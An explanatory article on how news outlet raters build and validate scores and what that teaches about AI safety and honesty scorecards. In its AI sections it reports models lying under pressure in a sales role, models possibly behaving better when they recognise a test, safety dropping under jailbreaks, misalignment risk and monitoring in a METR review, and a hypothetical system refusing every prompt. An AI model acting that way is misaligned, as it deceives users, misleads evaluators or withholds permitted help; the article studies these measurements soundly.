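# What news outlet ratings teach about rating AI models

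## What are outlet ratings, and why compare them with AI scorecards?

An outlet rating is a score or label for a whole news source, such as a newspaper's website, a television channel or a podcast. The organisation that issues the rating, called the rater, judges the source against a list of criteria and condenses the results into a number, a grade or a position on a chart. Some readers see ratings as icons beside their search results. Advertisers and technology companies license them in bulk. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard, a well-known rater, in 2018. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission, put its coverage at 38,742 sources.

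AI scorecards are newer than outlet ratings. Independent groups publish them to grade the safety and honesty of AI models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or of the companies that develop them. Anyone who makes one has to decide what to look at, who should judge, how to combine many answers into one grade, and what to do when the rated party objects. Outlet raters have been making these decisions in public for years, and researchers, critics and courts have examined the results.

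A source rating is in place before the next article appears, while a fact-check of a single claim comes only after publication, often when the falsehood has already spread widely, as NewsGuard objects. Source ratings are also useful to advertisers, who can't read every site that carries their ads. Software places most online ads, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit, chose to rate web domains because advertising money flows to domains.

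The drawback is that one number covers very different things. The journalism institute Poynter (2023) published an example from the rater Ad Fontes Media, whose reviewers had found strongly right-wing and strongly left-wing episodes of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. The average put the podcast near the political centre, so a listener learns very little from it about any one episode.

### How NewsGuard makes a score

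NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. The table follows an invented regional news site, the Eastmere Courier, from the first draft of its rating to an update a year later.

| Criterion | Points | Draft | Published | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
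| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
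| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **87.5** | **47.5** |

A reviewer, whom NewsGuard calls an analyst, reads the site and finds that the Courier deletes its mistakes without saying so and doesn't name its owner. Its draft score is 80 points. NewsGuard seeks comment from any site that seems likely to fail a criterion, and the Courier's editor responds by adding a page about the owner and publishing corrections of the errors the reviewer pointed out. The ownership page earns 7.5 points, but the corrections earn nothing yet, because NewsGuard's listed reasons for failing include correcting errors only as a result of its review.

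At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard publishes the Courier's score of 87.5, "Generally Credible", with a "Nutrition Label" that explains each pass and fail with examples and includes the outlet's reply and the names of the writer and editors. NewsGuard aims to update every rating at least once a year. By the next review, the Courier has run a series of false stories about a vaccine and corrected none of them. It loses the 22 points for false content and also the 18 for responsible reporting, because NewsGuard lists failing the heaviest criterion as a reason for failing the second heaviest. Its score falls to 47.5 and its label becomes "Proceed with Caution", which NewsGuard gives to sites it describes as unreliable.

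NewsGuard's scores are exact sums of points that people award by judgment. Reviewers and editors decide whether a site has a "significant level" of false content, a criterion worth 22 points, and no number defines that level. NewsGuard also concedes that pass-or-fail marking can make scores less precise, but defends it as the only workable way for people to rate thousands of sites.

The weights have some odd consequences. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria and passes the other seven scores exactly 60, which is enough for "Credible with Exceptions". Such a site would probably lose the points for corrections too, since leaving serious falsehoods uncorrected is a ground for failing that criterion. A site that has published nothing false can fall to 57.5, which counts as unreliable, if it issues no corrections, mixes news with opinion, and does not name its owner, editor or writers.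 Whether that is a defect depends on what "unreliable" is supposed to mean.

### What the other raters score

Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that has rated outlets for more than a decade, gives separate scores for political lean and factual reporting. Its *Methodology* bases 40% of the factual score on failed fact-checks, 25% each on sourcing and transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor has the final say. A separate credibility score combines the factual rating with points for political moderation, traffic and age. A new site with a "High" factual rating, a "Left" or "Right" label and few visitors gets four points out of ten, or medium credibility. Even if its reporting has not improved, the same site gets seven points, or high credibility, once it is ten years old and has more than three million page views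 a month.

Ad Fontes Media rates an outlet by first scoring individual articles and episodes. Three reviewers, who describe themselves as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning, each score an item for reliability and political bias. They immediately compare scores on a video call and can revise them after discussion, and the average becomes the item's score. The outlet's rating is a weighted average of its item scores, and Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* gives more weight to poor or highly biased items. The exact weights are a trade secret, so an outsider who had every item's score still could not recompute the outlet's rating.

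AllSides rates only political lean, on a scale from −6 (left) to +6 (right). It uses panels of six to nine reviewers from across the political spectrum, and surveys in which ordinary Americans rate articles without knowing the source. It gives each rating a confidence level based on how many methods it used and whether their results agree. AllSides aims to reflect the average judgment of all Americans, so a "Center" rating describes where the public would place an outlet and doesn't imply that the outlet is accurate. AllSides declines to rate accuracy "because we do not assume we know the truth".

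For the Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (2022), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin rated the disinformation risk of 69 US news sites on 16 indicators. Three reviewers independently read each sampled article as plain text, without the names of the outlet or the journalist, while other researchers checked the site's policies, such as those on corrections and funding. GDI based each site's risk label on its place among the 69, so a site could have landed in a worse category simply because the others were better. GDI itself warned that a "maximum-risk" label did not mean that anyone had found disinformation on the site. GDI has since changed direction, and its *Our Work* describes research into how harmful content earns money and lists no site ratings. Its chief executive, Clare Melford, still speaks of assessments for advertisers in *Giving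 Advertisers Choice is Free Market Capitalism, not Censorship* (2026).

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which began as an idea of the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, certifies an outlet's processes and does not assess the content of its articles. An outlet answers questions on 130 criteria about its ownership, revenue, editorial rules and handling of complaints, and can then hire an outside audit firm to check its compliance. According to the initiative's *FAQ*, the outlet pays for the audit and the certificate lasts two years. By the initiative's count, more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries take part, though an outlet can take part without being certified.

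Corrections show how much these choices matter. The Journalism Trust Initiative requires an outlet to have a systematic structure for correcting inaccuracies. NewsGuard neither requires a written corrections policy nor treats one as enough, because its reviewers look for at least one published correction a year. An outlet with an excellent policy that it never uses could do well in a review of its written policies and lose 12.5 points at NewsGuard. People who design AI scorecards face the same choice between rating a developer's safety policy and rating its model's behaviour, and a good grade for one is weak evidence about the other.

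### Agreement, validity and thresholds

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different reviewers, or different rating organizations, score the same thing. It matters because a score is of little use if it depends on who gave it. At Ad Fontes, three people discuss an article before settling their scores, so some of their agreement comes from the discussion. Agreement between reviewers who score independently is better evidence that the score doesn't depend on the reviewer. In early 2026 AllSides added a method in which six reviewers independently evaluate the same sample of content, although its stated reason was speed. Researchers also compare rating organizations by correlating their scores.

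Reviewers can agree closely on a score that isn't valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to measure. Three reviewers who count the bylines on a site will agree perfectly but may have learned nothing about whether the stories are true. Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) acknowledges that all its scores rest on the assumption that its chart is a valid way of rating news. NewsGuard admits that its ratings have a small validity problem. Highly professional outlets in dangerous places lose five points for withholding their writers' names, even though doing so protects the writers and has no bearing on the quality of their work.

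Error counts raise a similar problem, because popular sites attract more scrutiny whatever their standards. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a dataset that merges dozens of lists into scores for 24,118 web domains, corrects for this by dividing each site's tally of fact-checked items by its monthly visitors. Media Bias/Fact Check's published formula has no such correction, so a widely read outlet can collect more failed fact-checks than an obscure one that is just as careless.

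A threshold is the score at which a label changes. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced the end of a system in which sites with 60 points or more received a green mark and those below 60 a red one. Users of its browser extension now see the score instead. Julie Mastrine of AllSides complained to Poynter (2021) that an outlet might fall between two of her own organisation's five categories. Science Feedback, however, recommends broad categories over individual scores for most purposes. Both approaches have some merit. Under a 60-point threshold, sites scoring 61 and 99 receive the same label. But readers who see only scores may conclude that a site with 84 points is really better than one with 82, a distinction that a handful of human judgments can seldom support.

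### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outlet ratings and AI scorecards are both meant for people who cannot easily judge quality for themselves. An advertiser cannot inspect 44,000 websites, and a reader cannot tell from a well-written article whether anyone checked it. Similarly, a user cannot tell from an AI model's fluent answer whether it is right, and a company that buys access to a model cannot see how it would behave in situations the company has not tried. These people have a reason to rely on someone who can judge quality, but they then have to decide whether to trust that rater. Melford expects AI companies to need independent assessments of the content on which they train their models. GDI would be a natural supplier of these assessments, but they would rate training content, whereas a scorecard rates a model or the company that makes it.

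People disagree about the standards for both news outlets and AI models. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that 76% of US adults, but only 44% of journalists, thought journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. A rater that rewards balance therefore takes the public's side. Similarly, when an AI model refuses to explain how a poison works, one reviewer may consider the refusal safe, while another may think the model failed to help a student.

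Honesty is even harder to score. Global Disinformation Index observed that most definitions of disinformation depend on intent, which nobody can measure directly, and NewsGuard can fail a site for false content without knowing what its editors believed. An AI model is honest if it says what it holds to be true and admits what it does not know, so it can be honest and still be wrong. To score honesty separately from accuracy, a tester needs some evidence of what the model holds to be true, which a list of wrong answers does not provide.

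The rated parties are also powerful. NewsGuard attributes part of its conflict with the US government to lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster to which it had given a low score. The leading AI developers have far more money than most news outlets. They also control access to their models, at least before release, whereas no newspaper can withhold its published articles from a rater. Because there are only a few leading developers, a scorecard maker who falls out with one may lose access to a large part of the field.

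The comparison is weaker when it comes to gathering evidence. A reviewer who wants to know how the Eastmere Courier treats a false rumour has to wait until one comes along. A tester can put the same rumour to an AI model a thousand times, in different wordings, and to its competitors on the same afternoon. Outlet raters use politically balanced panels and anonymised articles partly because they can't run such an experiment on a newsroom. A newspaper also normally prints one article for all its readers, while a model composes a new answer for each user and may get it right nine times out of ten. A failure rate therefore suits a model better than NewsGuard's pass-or-fail marking.

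Models also change faster than outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check looks back over five years of fact-checks, which makes sense if a newsroom's habits last. An AI developer can replace a model within months, sometimes under the same product name, and a good score for the old version may not hold for the new one. Grades for the developer's practices should stay accurate longer, because the staff and policies usually outlast any one model.

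The most awkward difference is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. Outlet raters sample articles that the public received, and a newsroom could not easily produce different ones for reviewers without someone noticing. AI testers usually have to invent the situation. If the scenario is artificial or the question is familiar, a model may respond to those signs and behave better than it does in ordinary use, even if its developer never intended this. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the same signs would be present every time.

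## How are AI models scored for safety and honesty?

AI scorecards grade three things. One is a company's conduct, such as whether it lets outsiders test a model before release. Another is how much the company tells the public about its models and how it makes them. The last is a model's behaviour, which testers usually measure by sending it hundreds or thousands of prompts and checking the answers. A company can do well on one of these and poorly on another, for example by being open about careless practices or by releasing a well-behaved model while disclosing little about it.

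### Expert panels

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies, and no company got better than a C+.

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company pays people who find flaws in its models and how well it protects whistleblowers. A few are models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most of the evidence is public, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. The institute also sent all nine companies 35 survey questions about matters companies seldom publish, and five answered.

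The seven reviewers (six academics and the founder of a youth advocacy group) then give letter grades in the domains they know best. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. In the governance domain, one might care most about a company's legal structure and another about how it treats staff who raise concerns. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

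| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
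| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This domain has four indicators and information sharing has ten, but each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain evenly, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

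The letter grades depend on how the scores are rounded. On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7 and a D- is worth 0.7, and its table rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 therefore becomes a C+ and xAI's 0.65 becomes an F, although both are within 0.05 of the next grade. The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table but as a C+ in the text. NewsGuard's green and red marks had the same problem with thresholds, and in both cases the remedy is to read the numerical score.

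The institute tells its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards, which the Global Disinformation Index did not do with its old risk labels. All nine companies could therefore fail, and six did fail in existential safety.

A harder problem is that the overall grade combines conduct, disclosure and test results, the three things a scorecard can measure. The risk assessment domain mostly covers conduct, the information sharing domain mostly covers disclosure, and the current harms domain includes results from four sets of benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute concedes that when a company publishes little, reviewers struggle to tell whether its practices are poor or it just hasn't disclosed them. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it cannot check them.

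The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Perhaps companies that neglect safety also ignore questions about it. But reviewers also had less evidence of any good practices at these companies, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. It's impossible to tell from the grades alone how much each explanation contributes.

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates something narrower, the safety frameworks that companies publish. These documents set out what dangers a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. SaferAI assesses how well a framework identifies risks, whether it sets measurable limits, what protective measures the company promises and who is responsible for them. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks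 domain, but its own panel assigns the grades.

Companies can rewrite their frameworks, though. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if they approached certain dangers. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B-, because reviewers thought it the most detailed, although one of them complained that the company's retreat had undermined other companies' frameworks. The grade combines how detailed the framework is with how durable the company's commitment to it is.

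### Disclosure checklists

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores 13 AI developers only on what they disclose. These developers make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and other products run. Each developer can earn up to 100 points for publishing specific information, such as where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and what risks it tested for.

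Seven developers, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports as evidence, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that writes its own report can include information it has never disclosed before. This serves the index's purpose of making companies more open, but it gives cooperative companies an advantage.

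IBM scored highest, at 95. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI scored 14 each. Neither shares any information about its training data, the risks of its models or what it does to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although the team had changed some questions and added new companies. The largest developers scored in the middle. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* suggests that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

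Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers selling mainly to other businesses scored much higher on transparency than those that also serve consumers. The gap was widest for information about what goes into a model, such as data and labour, where business suppliers got about five times as many points on average. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, but the sample included only four business suppliers.

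The checklist has an advantage over a panel's grades because its questions are narrower. Two people looking for a published figure on energy use should usually agree on whether it exists, while they might well disagree about whether a company's safety strategy deserves a C or a D. But developers earn points for publishing the figure, whatever it is, so one that reports very high energy use scores better on that question than one that uses little and doesn't report it. The Journalism Trust Initiative's certificate has a similar limit.

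### Benchmarks with grades

Testers can find out how a model behaves without asking its developer. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, does this with a benchmark called AILuminate, which covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test in each language has 12,000 secret prompts, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model on the prompts used to score it.

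MLCommons uses other AI models to judge whether each response breaks its written standard, because there are too many responses for people to read. It then grades each system on the share of its responses that break the standard. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, most of them are defined relative to how safely two openly available systems responded on the same test.

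Suppose the reference result is 100 violations. A system with 40 violations would get Very Good because it has fewer than half as many as the reference. A system with 120 would get Good, one with 200 would get Fair, and one with 400 would get Poor because it has more than three times as many. Only Excellent has a fixed standard, which is fewer than one violation per thousand responses. "Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference systems, so readers learn little from it unless they know how safe those systems were.

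The test also barely measures usefulness. A system that refused every prompt would commit almost no violations, even if it turned away a nurse asking about overdoses. MLCommons can defend leaving usefulness out, because helpfulness and safety are separate qualities and a buyer may want to see each on its own. But a buyer who sees only the safety grade could choose a chatbot that isn't useful.

A model with a good grade can still fail when someone tries to break it. Several leading models have been rated Good or Very Good, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. MLCommons has drafted a separate benchmark for such attacks, known as jailbreaks. It measures how far a system's safety falls when prompts are written to get around its safeguards. A school might care most about the ordinary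 grade and a bank about the drop under attack, because they expect different users.

### Tests of honesty

Honesty tests usually measure either whether a model says what it believes or whether it admits what it does not know.

The firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model can answer or decline, and the benchmark rewards declining because most tests give points for right answers and take none away for wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that under that rule a model should always guess, as a student should on a multiple-choice exam with no penalty.

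The firm reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. The table shows an example with 100 questions and three invented models.

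| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Declined | 8 | 45 | 86 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| **Net score** | 68 | 45 | 6 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 13% | 9% | 29% |

Model A failed to get 20 questions right and gave a wrong answer to 12 of them, so its hallucination rate is 60%. Of the 92 answers it gave, 80 were right, but someone who saw the 60% figure in a headline could easily think that most of its answers are false. Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate because it declines almost every question, but more than a quarter of the answers it does give are wrong.

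Something like this happens in the real rankings for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions now that the firm has removed those that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It must therefore have given about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which puts its hallucination rate at about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B, which few people would choose as a source of facts, is third with 8%.

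Hallucination rates vary widely among other leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. In late October, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. It also reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, compared with 4% at medium effort. Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so changing it may noticeably affect the model's tendency to guess.

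These rates also change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Both rates were measured on the older set of questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become worse again.

A model can be more accurate than its rivals and still rarely admit that it doesn't know an answer. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Out of 100 questions, it would have answered about 37 wrongly and said it didn't know on only a handful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was less accurate but had a hallucination rate of 36%. Users who check every answer may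 prefer the more accurate model, while those who can't check would probably prefer the one that more often admits it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination 5%. A model that went from always declining when unsure to always guessing would need to gain 50 percentage points of accuracy to keep the same score. So the index discourages blind guessing, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell a knowledgeable model that guesses when unsure from a more cautious one that is good at coding.

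None of these numbers shows that a model lied. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to separate lies from honest mistakes. They pressure a model to answer a question falsely, for example by giving it a role with an interest in the answer. They also ask the same question neutrally, several times and in different ways, to find out what the model believes.

Ren and colleagues measure a model's honesty by comparing what it says under pressure with what it says under neutral questioning. For example, a model that has to sell magnetic bracelets might tell a customer that they cure arthritis. If it says under neutral questioning that they don't, the sales pitch counts as a lie. If it consistently says that they do, it is honest but wrong. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the neutral answers with the facts. The researchers found that larger models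 were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure.

A developer could object that a model in a sales role may be acting as instructed, not lying. But the customer in the example didn't ask for a performance and might stop taking medicine. The test is therefore most informative about businesses that give a chatbot a role and let the public talk to it. Another weakness is that the researchers infer what a model believes from what it says when nothing is at stake, so they have nothing to compare if the model has no settled view.

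NewsGuard rated news outlets before it began testing AI models. Its AI False Claims Monitor tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already circulating in the news. NewsGuard takes ten false claims and puts each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its staff then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or declined to answer.

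In August 2025, the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested repeated the false claims in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier. They also debunked the claims more often, in 65% of responses, up from 51%. Both rates rose because the share of responses in which the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to none, so the increase in repeated false claims was not simply a decline in quality.

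Failure rates ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude failed three, and one more failure would have raised its rate to 13%. The large differences are worth attention, but the small ones could easily be luck. The three kinds of prompt also test different things. Repeating a rumour in reply to a neutral question is usually an error of fact, whereas writing a false article for a propagandist is a failure of safety. Neither has to involve saying something the model holds to be false, so NewsGuard's figure is a poor measure of honesty, although it's useful to people who get their news from chatbots.

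### Written reviews without a grade

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sometimes publishes a review that argues for a conclusion but gives no grade. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR examined this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The evidence included Anthropic's published report and some material the company had withheld from the public version.

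METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training to prevent it. METR thought the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also made Anthropic's monitoring look worse to METR than the public evidence had.

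It's hard to see what letter grade METR could have given, since an A would be fair to the conclusion that the risk was low but a D might be fair to the evidence for it. More importantly, if the risk is low because the models are limited, it may stop being low when Anthropic releases a better one, and a reader who had seen only the grade would have no warning. NewsGuard's Nutrition Labels also give reasons, but readers can look at the score instead.

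Written reviews are difficult to compare or use in bulk. A purchasing office can put nine grades in a spreadsheet, but it would have to read nine reviews and then decide whether the reviewers had asked the same questions. Reviews of this depth also need access that the company controls. METR's review covers one company's claim about one kind of risk, and provides little evidence about whether Claude gives good medical advice or how it handles personal data.

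### Taking one score for another

A company's low safety grade doesn't necessarily mean that its model is dangerous to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warned its business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs. Alibaba Cloud, for example, got a D- overall and failed in risk assessment, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found its benchmark results "stronger than expected". A firm that wants a polite customer service chatbot could reasonably care more about those results than about Alibaba's missing safety framework, while a government worried about Alibaba's next model could reasonably care more about the framework.

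Good test results also don't guarantee that a model will behave well in actual use. Reviewers for the index marked companies down for harms in actual use, including lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides, even when the companies' models did well on benchmarks. Benchmarks cover only situations their makers thought of, usually in short exchanges, while some of the alleged harms involved people who had talked to a chatbot for months.

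A single company's conduct can also differ from what it discloses. Reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta was enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company.

Scores also differ in whether they rate a company or a specific model. The 2025 transparency index assessed companies through their flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced several times. A hallucination rate applies only to one version of a model at one effort setting. A hospital that chose a chatbot for its low hallucination rate would need to know which version and setting its supplier uses.

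## Do outlet raters agree with one another?

Outlet raters mostly agree on which news sources are better than others, but much less on which are good enough. Some of their agreement exists only because they use the same evidence or one another's ratings.

The main evidence comes from Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They gathered ratings of 11,520 web domains from six sources, including two that team members had compiled.

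| Rating set | Domains | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Scores on its nine criteria |
| Lasser's merged lists | 4,767 | Several organisations' lists of problem sites, on a common scale |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and political lean |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Unreliable sites only, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check's low-credibility ratings |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and political lean, for the outlets whose ratings were free to see |
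| Professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much eight fact-checkers trusted each site |

The sets of rated domains overlap less than one would expect from their sizes. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both rated 1,691 of the domains, but NewsGuard and the fact-checkers had only 44 in common.

Lin and colleagues rescaled every set of ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair. A Pearson correlation is 1 when one rater's scores rise in a straight line with the other's, and 0 when there is no such pattern. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and rank correlations, which compare only the order, ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in one rater's scores that the other's can account for, which is about 10% for the weakest pair and 74% for the strongest.

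A correlation also depends on which outlets are in the sample. The fact-checkers' 60 sites consisted of 20 mainstream outlets, 22 highly partisan sites and 18 that published fake news. If a rater could only tell National Public Radio from a fake news site, their scores on this list would still correlate fairly well with the experts' scores. A high correlation on such a mixed list is therefore weak evidence that raters can make harder distinctions, such as telling a good regional newspaper from a mediocre one.

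The Iffy index causes a different problem because it lists only bad sites. Lin and colleagues gave a 0 to every site on the index and a 1 to the other 10,132. The site What Does It Mean therefore scored 1, although the fact-checkers had given it 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check 0.11. Cases like this make the raters seem to disagree more than they do. But the index takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, so those two are bound to agree to some extent.

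### Filling the gaps

Lin and colleagues also wanted a single score for every domain, but most raters had not rated most of the domains. They filled the gaps by imputation, which means estimating missing values from known ones. Suppose Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes have scored an outlet but the fact-checkers haven't. A program predicts the fact-checkers' score from how their scores relate to the other two raters' scores on other outlets. The program had only 60 real fact-checker scores to work from, and more than 99% of the scores in the fact-checkers' column are predictions.

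The researchers then used principal component analysis to turn many columns of scores into one. Each domain can be pictured as a point on a graph with one axis for each column. If the raters broadly agree, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis draws a line along the length of the cloud, and a domain's position on that line, called the first principal component, becomes its combined score. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, the Daily Caller 0.47 and Natural News 0.00.

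The first component, a single number for each outlet, explained 68% of the variance in the scores. Not all of that reflects agreement between raters, because the six sources supplied 16 columns, and at least six of those were averages or minimums that naturally move with the columns they were calculated from. The team also filled in the missing scores under several settings and kept the dataset with the highest average correlation. Their method recovered missing scores fairly well in simulations, and giving more weight to popular domains hardly changed the correlations. Still, the scores that raters actually gave are better evidence of agreement than the completed dataset.

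### The same order with different labels

Two raters can put outlets in the same order and still disagree about which ones are unreliable. If one rater marks every outlet 20 points lower than another does, their scores correlate perfectly, but many more outlets will fall below any given threshold. These are some of the scores that Lin and colleagues published:

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
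|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

NewsGuard and the fact-checkers put the first five outlets in the same order. But at a threshold of 0.60, which NewsGuard used to use, NewsGuard fails three of them and the fact-checkers fail four, including the *Chicago Tribune*. Ad Fontes fails only two, because it scores Fox News at 0.61.

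Across the full lists, 80% of the fact-checkers' domains score below 0.60, compared with 29% of Ad Fontes's. Much of this gap exists because the lists cover different outlets. Forty of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were highly partisan or fake, while Ad Fontes's free ratings mostly covered outlets of good quality. But 80% of 60 is 48, so at least eight of the 20 mainstream outlets must also have scored below 0.60. The fact-checkers were therefore also harsher, or used the scale differently.

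Raters disagree about Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. Media Bias/Fact Check places it well above Fox News, but the fact-checkers place it below Breitbart, so no choice of threshold would reconcile them. Perhaps the fact-checkers, who had to say how much they trusted each site, gave low marks to sites they barely knew.

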